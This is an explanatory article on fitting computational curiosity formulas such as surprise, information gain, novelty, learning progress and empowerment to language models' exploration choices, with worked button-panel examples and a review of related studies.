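# Fitting computational curiosity models to language model exploration behavior

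## What is being compared, and why the answer is disputed

Computational models of curiosity are formulas that predict what a person or an animal will look at, try out or ask about when no external reward depends on the choice. Psychologists, neuroscientists and robotics researchers developed them over several decades. In the 2020s, to find out what governs exploration in large language models, researchers began applying these formulas and the laboratory tasks that go with them to the models, which are the text-predicting systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. One possible explanation that needs no curiosity formula is that the models learned to explore from the many examples of curious people in the human writing they were trained on.

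Suppose a researcher tells a language model that it is in front of a panel with a red, a green and a blue button. The model may press any of them or none, and a line of text will describe what happens after each press. There is no score and no task. The red button always lights a lamp, and the green button always rings a bell. The blue button does different things on different presses, following a rule the model has not worked out. The model presses red once and green twice, then presses blue and keeps pressing it.

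The model may press the blue button because it values finding things out. On this drive explanation, something inside the model marks the blue button as the option with the most to learn from, and this causes the choice. Alternatively, the model may be continuing a text, which we call the imitation explanation. Stories, laboratory notebooks and game walkthroughs are full of people who find an unexplained button and keep pressing it, so the most likely next line is another press of blue. Both explanations predict the same presses, so a record of the presses alone cannot decide between them.

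Real episodes are harder to interpret. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave coding assistants a simulated body on a small island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, but no task. An automatic prompt told them to continue whenever they stopped. One agent noticed that a hard throw of the rock produced new cubes, and threw it three more times to check. But the agents in the main runs, unlike five further agents, had started with a file that described them as curious, easily bored and interested in learning, so they may have been imitating a curious character. Cloos and colleagues argue that replay of memorized examples cannot fully explain the behavior, because the island was new to the agents and what they learned there improved their later performance. This rules out plain copying, but the agents could still have been imitating a curious character in a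 new setting, just as a novelist can put one in a place that no earlier book describes.

The wording of the prompt matters a good deal. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) contains a prompt with five colored buttons, much like the panel above, but that prompt tells the model to collect information about each button's payout over twenty presses and then pick the best one. A model that presses the least familiar button in that setting is following its instructions.

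Models also don't all behave like the one in the example. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, let five models choose freely which of six potions to learn to brew. Some models found one recipe that worked and kept repeating it, while the 175 people in the comparison group gradually learned a range of recipes. This is hard to reconcile with the drive explanation. It is also hard to reconcile with a crude version of the imitation explanation, because a system that simply did what people do should have behaved more like them.

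### What the model has learned before it meets the buttons

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a text reads "She had tried the red one twice, so she pressed the" and the next word is "blue". If the model gave "blue" a probability of 0.6, the penalty is −ln 0.6 = 0.51; at a probability of 0.8, it would be 0.22. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower this penalty over a vast amount of text. This process doesn't reward the model for finding anything out, but it does reward predicting what curious people do next, and a model that does this well probably has to keep some track of what the character in the text already knows.

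Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token prediction, on example conversations. They then train the model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one. Many finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and the kinds of attempt that score well become more likely. For example, if one attempt at a programming task inspects an unfamiliar file, solves the task and scores 1, and another guesses and scores 0, the update might raise the probability of inspecting from 0.30 to 0.35.

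*Olmo 3* (2025) documents these stages for a family of open models. Developers of some open models also publish checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) after each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses three such base models, one of which also has a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without first training on example conversations. Researchers can therefore give a model the same panel of buttons after each stage of its training.

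Under the drive explanation, the drive most plausibly comes from reinforcement learning. If probing was rewarded across thousands of tasks, a model might keep probing even when it is no longer rewarded. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, take a view closer to imitation. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters during its training on text, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the user is dealing with something like a character in a story. In *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same idea, Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately trains its models to be human-like in some ways, such as being warm in conversation.

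The persona view does not settle the dispute, though. To continue the story of a curious character in a situation no text has described, a model may have to work out what would be informative there. If so, imitating the character already involves the calculation that a drive would need.

### From a reward to a probability, and from a probability to a score

A drive-based model is a formula that predicts choices on the assumption that the chooser seeks an intrinsic reward. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) describes such rewards as internal signals that change with the chooser's experience and encourage exploration without any external reward. The main candidates are surprise (how improbable an observation was), information gain (how far it changes the chooser's beliefs), learning progress (how fast prediction errors are falling) and empowerment (how many distinguishable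 futures the chooser can bring about). Surprise is the easiest to compute. It is −ln p, where p is the probability the chooser had assigned to the outcome, so an outcome expected with probability 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69 and one expected with probability 0.99 gives 0.01.

Under these definitions, "the button it understands least" is ambiguous. If blue lights the lamp or rings the bell at random, half the time each, a thousand presses will teach the chooser those odds thoroughly. The next press still yields 0.69 in surprise but almost no information gain. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyzes a similar case, where an agent rewarded for surprise prefers to keep a random display running although it learns nothing from it. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) attributes the fault to a failure to separate what is learnable from noise. A model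 that kept pressing a random blue button forever would be evidence for surprise and against information gain.

A reward is not yet a prediction. The formula first gives each button a value, which is the intrinsic reward the chooser can expect from pressing it, often with some allowance for rewards further on. A choice rule then turns the values into probabilities. The usual rule is the softmax:

P(k) = exp(β·V(k)) / Σ exp(β·V(i))

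Here V(k) is the value of button k, the sum runs over all the buttons, and β is the inverse temperature, which the researcher estimates from the data. The higher β is, the more closely choices follow value. Suppose blue has a value of 0.5 and the other two buttons have 0.1 each. With β = 5, the probability of choosing blue is 12.18 / (12.18 + 1.65 + 1.65) = 0.79. With β = 1 it drops to 0.43, and with β = 0 every button has a probability of one third, whatever its value.

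The inverse temperature, β, is easy to confuse with the sampling temperature, which the experimenter sets to control the randomness of a language model's output. β describes the resulting choices, and the two need not correspond. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reports that altering the sampling temperature did not systematically change the models' basic exploration strategies. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) fits a reward-learning model to language models' choices and reports β estimates at the upper limit, which indicates that the language models almost always chose the option with the highest learned value.

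An imitation predictor might use the share of human participants who pressed blue at the same point in the same game, or the probability that a base model gives to "blue" as the next word of the transcript. It has no intrinsic reward, but it also produces a probability for each button, so the two kinds of predictor can be compared directly.

Predictors in that competition are scored by log-likelihood, which is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities they gave to the buttons the language model pressed. This is the base model's training penalty with the sign reversed, and the total closest to zero wins. Suppose the language model pressed blue, blue and then red. A drive-based model had given those presses probabilities of 0.79, 0.70 and 0.11, for a total of −0.24 − 0.36 − 2.21 = −2.80. An imitation predictor had given them 0.60, 0.60 and 0.30, for a total of −0.51 − 0.51 − 1.20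 = −2.23. The imitation predictor wins, although it was less confident on both presses of blue, because the drive-based model gave red such a low probability. Guessing one third each time would have scored −3.30.

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, warn that a model with a separate parameter for every choice, each set to whatever the person did, would fit perfectly but explain nothing. They also insist that competing models must not be strawmen. This matters most for the imitation predictor, because a careless one will lose to almost any curiosity formula, and its defeat will then look like evidence of a drive.

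### Predicting, computing and causing

In the minimal sense needed here, a drive is an internal state or process that causes a system to make choices across situations in pursuit of some kind of outcome for its own sake. This means that the system acts to bring about the outcome when neither an instruction nor any further use for the outcome explains the action. This definition doesn't imply that the system feels anything.

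Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard for curiosity in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*. They require a part of the system that predicts how the environment will respond, improves during the interaction, and steers action towards further improvement. Its gains must also last after the original observations have left the model's context window. They conclude that current language model agents explore by chance variation, since their weights stay fixed while they act. Even if they are right, the question about the blue button remains open, because a system with fixed weights that forgets everything at the end of a conversation could still have a drive in the minimal sense. They add that when the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network, we should conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, which is a weaker claim than that the system lacks it.

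When a curiosity formula fits a language model's choices well, it is easy to confuse three claims: that the formula predicts the choices, that the model computes the quantity in the formula, and that this quantity causes the choices. A good log-likelihood on new data supports only the claim about prediction. Each press of a button usually leaves less to learn from the next, so a model that only counted presses and favored the least-pressed button could appear to seek information gain. Showing that the model computes the quantity requires examining its internals, and showing that the quantity causes the choices requires changing it inside the model and checking whether the choices change too.

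Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, collected evidence on all three. Their models played Little Alchemy 2, a game in which the player combines elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. For prediction, they regressed the models' choices on each element's uncertainty (a bonus for elements the player has rarely used) and empowerment (roughly how many further discoveries it opens up). For computation, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate components, to find the components in Llama 3.1 70B that best tracked the two quantities. The correlations were 0.73 for uncertainty and 0.55 for empowerment, and they then switched those components off.

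Switching off the empowerment component made the model's choices follow empowerment even less than before. This is fair evidence that the component has a causal role, but a small one, because the choices had barely followed empowerment to begin with. So a network can represent a quantity and hardly use it. The uncertainty result is harder to interpret. Switching off that component made most of the model's moves invalid, and a component whose removal disrupts the whole game could be doing almost anything. The correlation of 0.73 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the uncertainty bonus depends only on the number of trials and how often the player has used the element. A component that counted mentions of a word would also correlate with it.

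Even a quantity that causes choices may not be a drive. A model given the five-button prompt, which orders it to collect information, may well compute information gain and act on it, but it would do so because of the order. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test that comes closer to detecting a drive. Among actions that are similarly useful for the task, the system should prefer the more informative one, and this preference should vanish when the experimenter removes the internal signal.

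### Where research stands

Researchers have been fitting curiosity formulas to people for about two decades. Gruaz and colleagues list experiments in which novelty, surprise, information gain, rate of progress or empowerment described what participants did, with different formulas succeeding in different experiments. A formula that fits people may also fit a language model only because the model learned from people's writing. Work on language models is much newer. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, tested an early model on a two-option gambling game and found no sign of deliberate information seeking. They used generated games because on well-known textbook problems they could not tell whether the model was reasoning or "merely behaving like a parrot". Over the next few years, researchers began fitting choice formulas to language models. No published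 study appears to have compared information gain, surprise, learning progress and empowerment with one another and with a predictor built from human text. Pan and colleagues come closest, but they tested only uncertainty and empowerment, without a text-based predictor.

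## Writing each curiosity account as a prediction of choice

Most accounts of curiosity don't specify a probability for each choice. The claim that people seek surprise, for example, leaves open how they form expectations, how far ahead they look and how consistently they act on their preferences. Gruaz and colleagues make the same assumptions about these for almost every reward they simulate, so their agents differ mainly in what they seek. The agents turn rewards into values and values into choice probabilities with a softmax, as already described, but they start from their own estimates of what their actions lead to.

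### From counts to choices

A panel with four buttons can show how the accounts differ. Each press lights a lamp either red or blue. Button A has given red ten times out of ten. A coin flip decides the color of button B, and its ten presses gave red, red, blue, blue, red, blue, blue, red, red, blue. Nobody has pressed button C. Button D has alternated over ten presses, starting with red, so it has also given five of each color.

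Before first pressing a button, the player considers every chance of red from 0 to 1 equally likely. With this uniform prior, the estimated probability of red is (reds + 1) / (presses + 2), which is 11/12 for A and 1/2 for each of the others. Gruaz and colleagues use a weaker prior, equivalent to one observation rather than the uniform prior's two. It would raise A's estimate to 10.5/11, so the choice of prior slightly affects the predictions.

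The value of an action, its Q-value, combines the immediate reward with what may come later:

Q(s, a) = Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the player's present situation, a is the action, and the sum runs over the situations s′ that may follow. P̂ is the estimated probability of each s′, R is the intrinsic reward for it, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available from there. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks rewards that lie further ahead. The future term, γ max Q(s′, a′), matters a great deal in a maze, because a dull corridor may lead to an interesting room. On the panel, every press leaves the player in front of the same four buttons, so this term adds the same amount to all four values. Adding the same amount to every option doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the predicted choice depends only on the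 expected immediate reward.

The player receives the reward R for an outcome only after pressing, so the choice has to depend on the reward expected beforehand. Suppose the reward is surprise, measured in bits. The logarithm then has base 2, and a fair coin flip yields 1 bit. Red from A yields 0.126 bits and blue would yield 3.585 bits. Since the player expects red with probability 11/12, the expected surprise is 11/12 × 0.126 + 1/12 × 3.585 = 0.41 bits. Explaining a press of A by the 3.585 bits it produced would be using the result of the press to predict the press. The outcome does matter for the next choice, because it changes the player's beliefs. After one blue, A's expected surprise rises from 0.41 to 0.62 bits.

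### Surprise and information gain

The measure −log p comes from information theory. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) traces the related idea of rewarding prediction error to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for artificial agents in 1991. Surprise depends only on the estimated probability of each outcome. Its expected value is 0.41 bits for A and 1 bit for each of B, C and D. With an inverse temperature of 5 per bit, the surprise model chooses each of those three 33% of the time and A about 2%. The model doesn't distinguish a coin the player has watched ten times from a button nobody has touched. Like the random blue button, B keeps its value of about 1 bit however often the player presses it.

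Information gain leaves out the surprise that would remain if the player knew the button's true odds:

IG(a) = H(outcome) − E[H(outcome | true odds)]

H is the entropy, or expected surprise, and E averages over all the odds the player still considers possible. For C, the first term is 1 bit. Knowing C's odds would leave an entropy between almost 0 bits, if the lamp were nearly predictable, and 1 bit, if it were a coin flip. The average is 0.72 bits, so the expected information gain from one press is 0.28 bits. For B, ten presses have made extreme odds unlikely, so an average of 0.94 bits would remain and the gain is 0.06 bits. A's gain is 0.05 bits and D's is 0.06 bits. At the same inverse temperature, the information-gain model chooses C about 50% of the time and each of the others 16% or 17%.

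B and C have the same estimated probability of red and differ only in how sure the player is of that estimate. Calculating information gain therefore requires the full distribution of the player's beliefs, which makes it harder to compute than surprise, particularly when those beliefs should be the language model's own.

After 100 presses of B, half of them red, the expected gain is down to 0.007 bits. Once the player has learned every button equally well, expected gain gives no reason to prefer one over another. Gruaz and colleagues also derive that an agent seeking information gain acts at random in the long run. Random noise such as television static will capture a system that seeks surprise, but not one that seeks information gain as defined here, although Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) write in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* that noise will capture systems seeking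 information gain.

Part of the confusion comes from the names. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) treats information gain as one way of rewarding surprise, and *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) equates it with "Bayesian surprise". Papers that use the same name may also use different formulas. The gain defined above equals the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the player's new beliefs from the old ones. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is not symmetric. Measuring the old beliefs against the new ones raises C's value from 0.28 to 0.44 bits and its share of choices from 50% to 69%, and moves A slightly ahead of B. Gruaz and colleagues instead compare the predicted colors before and after the press, rather than beliefs about the odds. On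 the panel, this gives C only 0.085 bits and reduces its share to 33%.

### The alternating button

So far B and D have received identical values, even though D follows an obvious rule, because the player only counts colors. *Seeking the new, learning from the unexpected* (Modirshanechi, 2024), a doctoral thesis at EPFL, describes observers that predict each outcome from a cue. When the cue is the previous outcome, the observer learns separately what follows red and what follows blue.

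D's last color was blue, and red has followed all four of its earlier blues. With a uniform prior, the new observer assigns red a probability of (4 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 5/6, and D's expected surprise falls from 1 bit to 0.65. After blue, B has shown red twice and blue twice, so its expected surprise stays at 1 bit. Under the surprise model, D's share of choices drops from 33% to 8%. Information gain is nearly the same for the two buttons, at 0.11 bits for B and 0.10 for D, because the observer has only four relevant presses of each and its estimates for both are still uncertain.

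Every curiosity formula thus assumes something about what the chooser can represent. Suppose a language model keeps pressing B and ignores D. A surprise formula paired with a counting observer cannot explain this, and it will fit worse than a rival formula even if the model does seek surprise, because the counting observer cannot represent sequences. Pairing the same surprise reward with an observer that can represent them would test it fairly.

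### Novelty

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne linked curiosity to novelty in 1950. Gruaz and colleagues give a state s the reward −log p(s), where p(s) is roughly the share of past observations that were of that state. Calculating this reward requires only counts of past visits, and the only prediction an agent needs to make about an action is which state it leads to. An agent that seeks novelty for long enough visits all states about equally often, because a state becomes more rewarding while it is neglected.

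The novelty model's predictions for the panel depend on what counts as a state. If each button is a state, A, B and D have ten visits each and a novelty of 1.60 bits, while C has a novelty of 6.95 bits, so the model chooses C almost every time. If the states are the two colors, the player has seen red 20 times and blue 10 times across all buttons. Blue is therefore more novel, and the expected novelty is 1.08 bits for B, C and D and 0.68 bits for A. The model then chooses C only 32% of the time. The version that treats buttons as states resembles the count-based uncertainty bonus that Pan and colleagues fitted.

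An outcome can be surprising without being novel. A second blue in a row from D would surprise an observer who has noticed the alternation, even though blue itself is familiar. Modirshanechi therefore treats novelty and surprise as distinct quantities. *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (2025) disputes that the boundary is sharp. It places both on a continuous range of measures indexed by a number α, with novelty at 0 and surprise at −1, and suggests inferring α from behavior. If that is right, a fit that rules out both pure novelty and pure surprise might still be compatible with a measure between them.

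### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's second proposal of 1991 was to reward the improvement of predictions. An agent of this kind should lose interest in what it has mastered and also in what it cannot learn. To compute learning progress, a researcher needs a record of prediction errors and a decision about which errors to compare. On the panel, one option is to take the average surprise over the first five presses of a button and subtract the average over the last five:

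LP(a) = earlier error − recent error

For A, the average fell from 0.52 to 0.17 bits per press, a progress of 0.34. For B and D, it fell from 1.18 to 1.11, a progress of 0.08. The sequence observer again gives different values, with progress of 0.49 bits on D and 0.11 on B. Learning progress separates the two buttons far better than information gain did, because it measures what the player has already learned. For the same reason, it favors A, even though the player has little left to learn from it.

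C has no errors to compare, so its learning progress is undefined until the researcher adds a starting assumption. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) sets the reward to zero until the agent has stored enough errors. Applied to the counting player, this rule gives C 11% of choices and A 59%. If the player instead assumes that an untried button will improve as quickly as A did, C gets 40%. Both figures for C reflect the choice of starting assumption, which a paper might mention only in a line of its algorithm, so they are little evidence about curiosity.

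The time window can matter even more. In a one-step version that Bhaskara and Wang describe, the reward is the learner's error on an outcome before it updates minus its error on the same outcome afterwards. For C, the error falls from 1 bit to 0.58 whichever color comes up, so the expected progress is 0.42 bits. Expected progress is 0.11 bits for B and D and 0.08 for A, and C's share rises to 62%. This version still depends on a starting assumption, which is now the uniform prior.

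Progress can also be negative. If A suddenly gives five blues, its average surprise jumps from 0.17 to 2.42 bits, for a learning progress of −2.24. A model that rewards signed progress then predicts almost no presses of A. A model that rewards the absolute change predicts a press of A almost every time. The rationale for using the absolute change is that a sudden rise in error means there is something new to learn. Data from a stable task cannot distinguish these two models.

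Hou and colleagues show that a measure based on a single earlier version of the learner can be negative even when the learner has gained information. They therefore use the expected earlier error, and call the resulting reward a monotone indicator of information gain. But they prove only that, under the theorem's assumptions, the reward is at least as large as a fixed multiple of the information gain, and is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The two can still rank activities differently.

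Bhaskara and Wang subtract a different baseline, the error that would remain after unlimited practice (the floor). Raw prediction error is the special case where the floor is zero, and one-step progress is the case where the error just after the update replaces the floor. B's floor is 1 bit, so its reward is zero. They add that the floor in practice depends on what the learner can represent. A player who only counts colors will never predict D better than chance, so for that player D's floor is also 1 bit and D gives no reward either.

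### Empowerment

Daniel Polani and colleagues introduced empowerment in research on how intelligence might emerge in simple organisms, as Yiu and colleagues recount. The formula is:

Emp(s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

The first term is the variety of next states S′ that can follow from state s. The second is the uncertainty about S′ that remains once the action A is known. The maximum is over all ways of distributing choices among the actions. Calculating this requires the outcome probabilities of every action in a state, including those the player does not take. The formula rewards arriving in a state where actions have many distinct and predictable results.

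Suppose that A now also opens a room with four levers, each of which always produces its own result, while after B, C or D the player can do only one thing. The room has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the other buttons lead to 0. At an inverse temperature of 5, the model chooses A more than 99.9% of the time. The lamps have no effect on its choice. If two of the levers did the same thing, the room's empowerment would be 1.58 bits, and if all four produced results at random, it would be 0.

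This assumes that the player knows what the levers do. Most work on empowerment does too, but Gruaz and colleagues also simulated agents that had to estimate the effects of their actions. With a uniform prior over the four results, a player who has never pulled a lever expects the same from all of them, so the estimated empowerment is 0 and all four buttons are equally attractive. One pull of each lever raises the estimate to 0.08 bits, and ten pulls of each raise it to 0.91, but an agent that seeks estimated empowerment has no reason to begin pulling. In the simulations, such agents mostly stayed in places they already knew, and only agents given the true probabilities settled in the region with the most options.

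Yiu and colleagues point to a further variant, in which the agent seeks gains in empowerment, above all by building a better causal model. This would make the first pulls of the levers worthwhile. But a player who discovers that button B is a coin flip understands the panel better without controlling any more of it, which is a problem for Yiu and colleagues' claim that a more accurate causal model necessarily increases empowerment.

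### What the inverse temperature can and cannot absorb

The table lists the values, in bits, for a player who only counts colors. The last column gives the chance of choosing C at an inverse temperature of 5 per bit.

| Formula | A | B | C | D | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.41 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Information gain, new beliefs against old | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 50% |
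| Information gain, old beliefs against new | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 69% |
| Information gain, change in predicted colors | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.085 | 0.004 | 33% |
| Novelty of the button | 1.60 | 1.60 | 6.95 | 1.60 | nearly 100% |
| Novelty of the color | 0.68 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 32% |
| Learning progress over ten presses, C set to 0 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 11% |
| Learning progress in one step | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 62% |
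| Empowerment, levers known | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nearly 0% |
| Empowerment, levers untried | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

Some of these differences come only from scale. The version of information gain based on predicted colors gives C a 33% probability at an inverse temperature of 5, but at about 13.5 it gives 50%, like the standard version. Holding the inverse temperature fixed across formulas would make some of them look worse only because of their units. Gruaz and colleagues tuned the inverse temperature separately for each reward in most of their simulations, and in another analysis they divided each reward by its standard deviation.

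However, no inverse temperature above zero can change which button a formula ranks highest. One version of learning progress ranks C as the best button and the other ranks it as the worst, and fitting cannot reconcile them. A study that reports a poor fit for "learning progress" has therefore tested only one version of it.

Scale also matters when a researcher combines rewards. Gruaz and colleagues found that agents seeking a weighted sum of novelty and information gain explored almost as well as the best agents in nearly all their environments. On the panel, an equally weighted sum would be almost the same as novelty alone, since novelty would supply about 96% of C's advantage over B.

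### Eighteen definitions of surprise

Modirshanechi analyzes ten published measures of surprise. Most of them split into two versions when the observer believes that the environment can change without warning, which makes 18 definitions. They fall into four groups by what they measure: failed predictions, signs that the environment has changed, failed predictions weighted by the observer's confidence, and information gain. Believing that the environment can change can also keep expected surprise above zero. A player who was otherwise certain of red from A, but thought there was a 10% chance before each press that the button had reset to unknown odds, would expect blue with probability 0.05. The expected surprise from pressing A would stay at 0.29 bits however often it gave red.

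Two definitions of surprise are indistinguishable, in Modirshanechi's sense, if one is a strictly increasing function of the other for every belief, cue and observation. Researchers then cannot use brain recordings or reaction times to tell them apart. −log p is always indistinguishable from the "state prediction error", which is 1 − p. It is also indistinguishable from the Bayes factor surprise, the probability of an outcome under the prior divided by its probability under current beliefs, when the prior makes all outcomes equally likely. When outcomes are categories coded as a single 1 among zeros, the absolute prediction error is twice the state prediction error. For outcomes that follow a Gaussian distribution with a fixed variance, equal in all directions, the squared error is indistinguishable from −log p. Bayesian surprise, the information gain that compares old beliefs with new ones,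 never reduces to −log p because it depends on the full spread of beliefs.

These results concern the surprise of an outcome that has already occurred, and they don't carry over to choices. On the panel, where the prior is uniform, Bayes factor surprise and −log p are indistinguishable once the outcome is known. A blue from A has a Bayes factor of 6 and a red has one of 6/11, so the expected value before pressing A is 1/12 × 6 + 11/12 × 6/11 = 1. The expected value is also 1 for B, C and D. An agent that sought Bayes factor surprise would therefore be indifferent between the buttons, while one that sought −log p would avoid A.

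Even −log p and state prediction error, the pair that is always indistinguishable, can rank two options in opposite orders. A device with four results, of probability 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, has a higher expected −log p than a fair coin (1.36 bits against 1) but a lower expected state prediction error (0.48 against 0.50). Modirshanechi notes that the equivalence can fail when an analysis allows only certain functions of surprise, such as linear ones. A softmax over expected rewards is such an analysis, so a study of choices can distinguish definitions that a study of brain responses could not.

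### A rational account of novelty and complexity

In novelty theories, curiosity is greatest for what is least familiar, and in complexity theories it peaks somewhere between the familiar and the unknown. Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, derive both from one problem, in which an agent must choose which of the things around it to study now. It will meet some of them again, and will earn a reward each time it responds correctly.

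The agent's confidence c that it knows the right response grows with its exposure h, the number of past encounters, as c = 1 − exp(−λh), where λ is how quickly the thing can be learned. The value of everything the agent knows is the sum of p · c over all things, where p is the chance of meeting each one in the future. Dubey and Griffiths equate curiosity with the rate at which one more encounter would raise this value:

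curiosity = λ · p · exp(−λh)

If past encounters don't predict future ones, p is the same for everything and curiosity falls steadily with exposure, as novelty theories claim. If familiar things are more likely to return, p is proportional to h and curiosity follows h · exp(−λh), which rises and then falls, peaking at a confidence of about 63%. In Dubey and Griffiths's example, someone in San Francisco has no reason to wonder about the weather in Kakamega, a town in Kenya, until they get a job offer from there.

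On the panel, let λ be 0.1 for every button whose outcome can be learned. If p is equal for all buttons, curiosity about A is 37% of curiosity about C. If p is instead proportional to exposure, curiosity about C is zero, and curiosity about A is at its peak after ten presses. Curiosity about B is zero in both cases because nobody can learn the right response to a coin flip, which makes its λ zero. The same formula can therefore rank C first or last, depending on what the chooser expects to meet again. A researcher has to supply that expectation as an input, and one sentence in a language model's prompt about what comes next could change it.

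The formula also fits awkwardly with the idea of a drive. Dubey and Griffiths are deliberately neutral on whether the motive is intrinsic or extrinsic, and their derivation values knowledge for the rewards it brings later. A language model's choices could therefore follow the formula closely whether it was learning about the buttons for their own sake or to prepare for a test.

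## Measuring what the language model itself expects and learns

The values for buttons A to D came from an imaginary player who counts colors and starts from a uniform prior. Nobody knows whether a language model does either. Every curiosity formula needs a probability for each possible outcome, and the researcher must choose whether to get it from an ideal observer, the language model's token probabilities, or predictions the language model states when asked.

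### Three sources of beliefs

An ideal observer is a program that reads the same record as the language model and draws the best possible conclusions from it, given a prior. The counting player is a simple example. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues) builds an ideal observer for Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a hidden row of colored pegs. The program lists every possible row, removes those that contradict the answers so far, and predicts each new answer from the share of remaining rows that would produce it. An ideal observer needs no access to the language model, and two laboratories that use the same prior will get the same numbers. But it measures what could be learned from the record, and the language model may have learned less or known more beforehand.

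To measure the language model's own expectation, the researcher gives it the transcript up to "You press D. The lamp lights" and reads the probability of each possible continuation. A longer observation o consists of several tokens, whose probabilities multiply, so their surprises add up:

surprise(o) = −Σ log₂ p(token i | transcript, action, earlier tokens of o)

The researcher has to take this measurement from the environment's reply. The probability of "red" after "The lamp lights" shows what the model expects, whereas the probability of "D" after "You press" shows how likely it is to choose D. Amayuelas and colleagues criticize several published methods that compute a curiosity signal from the model's own output, because such a signal measures how varied the output is and doesn't measure anything about the environment.

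To get a stated prediction, the researcher asks the model before a press how likely D is to light red, and uses the number in its answer.

The three sources can lead to very different predictions of choice. Suppose D has alternated between red and blue so far, and the last color was blue. The counting observer gives red a probability of 1/2. The language model gives the token "red" a probability of 0.30 and "blue" 0.10, with the other 0.60 spread over "up", "green" and further words. Rescaling the probabilities of red and blue to sum to 1 gives red 0.75. When asked directly for the probability of red, the model answers 90%. D's expected surprise is therefore 1 bit under the counting observer, 0.81 bits under the token probabilities and 0.47 bits under the model's direct answer. If B's expected surprise is 1 bit under all three sources, a surprise formula with an inverse temperature of 5 per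 bit predicts that the model will choose B as often as D, 2.6 times as often, or 14 times as often, respectively.

### Observations the model receives but does not use

Language models often fail to treat every line of the transcript as evidence, as an ideal observer would. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) found this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by placing the complete solution to each task where the agent could easily find it. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the solution was a file in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and calendars, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The researchers ran each task ten times and counted how often the file or command came into view and how often the agent opened, ran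 or requested it.

On Terminal-Bench, agents saw the solution in 79–81% of runs and used it in 37–50%. On SWE-Bench, they saw it in 53–98% and used it in 6–17%. On AppWorld, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw the help text in 97.54% of runs and called the command in 0.53%. A more explicit label made no difference. Agents saw a SWE-Bench file whose name ended in "READ_THIS_FIRST" in 94.8% of runs and used it in 7%.

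Engländer and colleagues had another language model read the reasoning that followed each unused discovery to check whether the agents had suspected a trap. It found no case of suspicion. On SWE-Bench, the agents didn't mention the file in their reasoning after more than 96% of unused discoveries. Written reasoning may be incomplete, though. The agents also had a task to finish, so the results are little evidence of what they would do with free time. The models date from 2025, and raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its use of the solution on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37% of runs. Still, an ideal observer would have expected any agent that had seen the solution to know it, and so would have predicted most of these agents' next moves badly.

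### How wording affects token probabilities

Token probabilities come from the language model itself, but they reflect its expectations about wording as well as about the world. In the example above, 60% of the probability went to words other than the lamp's possible colors. Dividing each outcome's probability by the total for all possible outcomes corrects for this, but the researcher must be able to list those outcomes. That is easy for a panel but may be impossible in an open-ended game.

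Without the correction, a long description can look surprising merely because it is long. Twelve tokens, each predicted with probability 0.9, add up to 1.82 bits of surprise, compared with 1 bit for a coin flip. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) found this effect in a text game where the player waters seeds and feeds the grown plants to animals. The predictor was Phi-3-mini, a small language model from Microsoft. Growing a large animal took longer to describe than walking up to one, which helped make it harder to predict. When the researchers later changed the phrasing of the observations, the predictor no longer ranked the correct outcome among its top three for any kind of growth, even when its prompt included the rules it had gathered from play.

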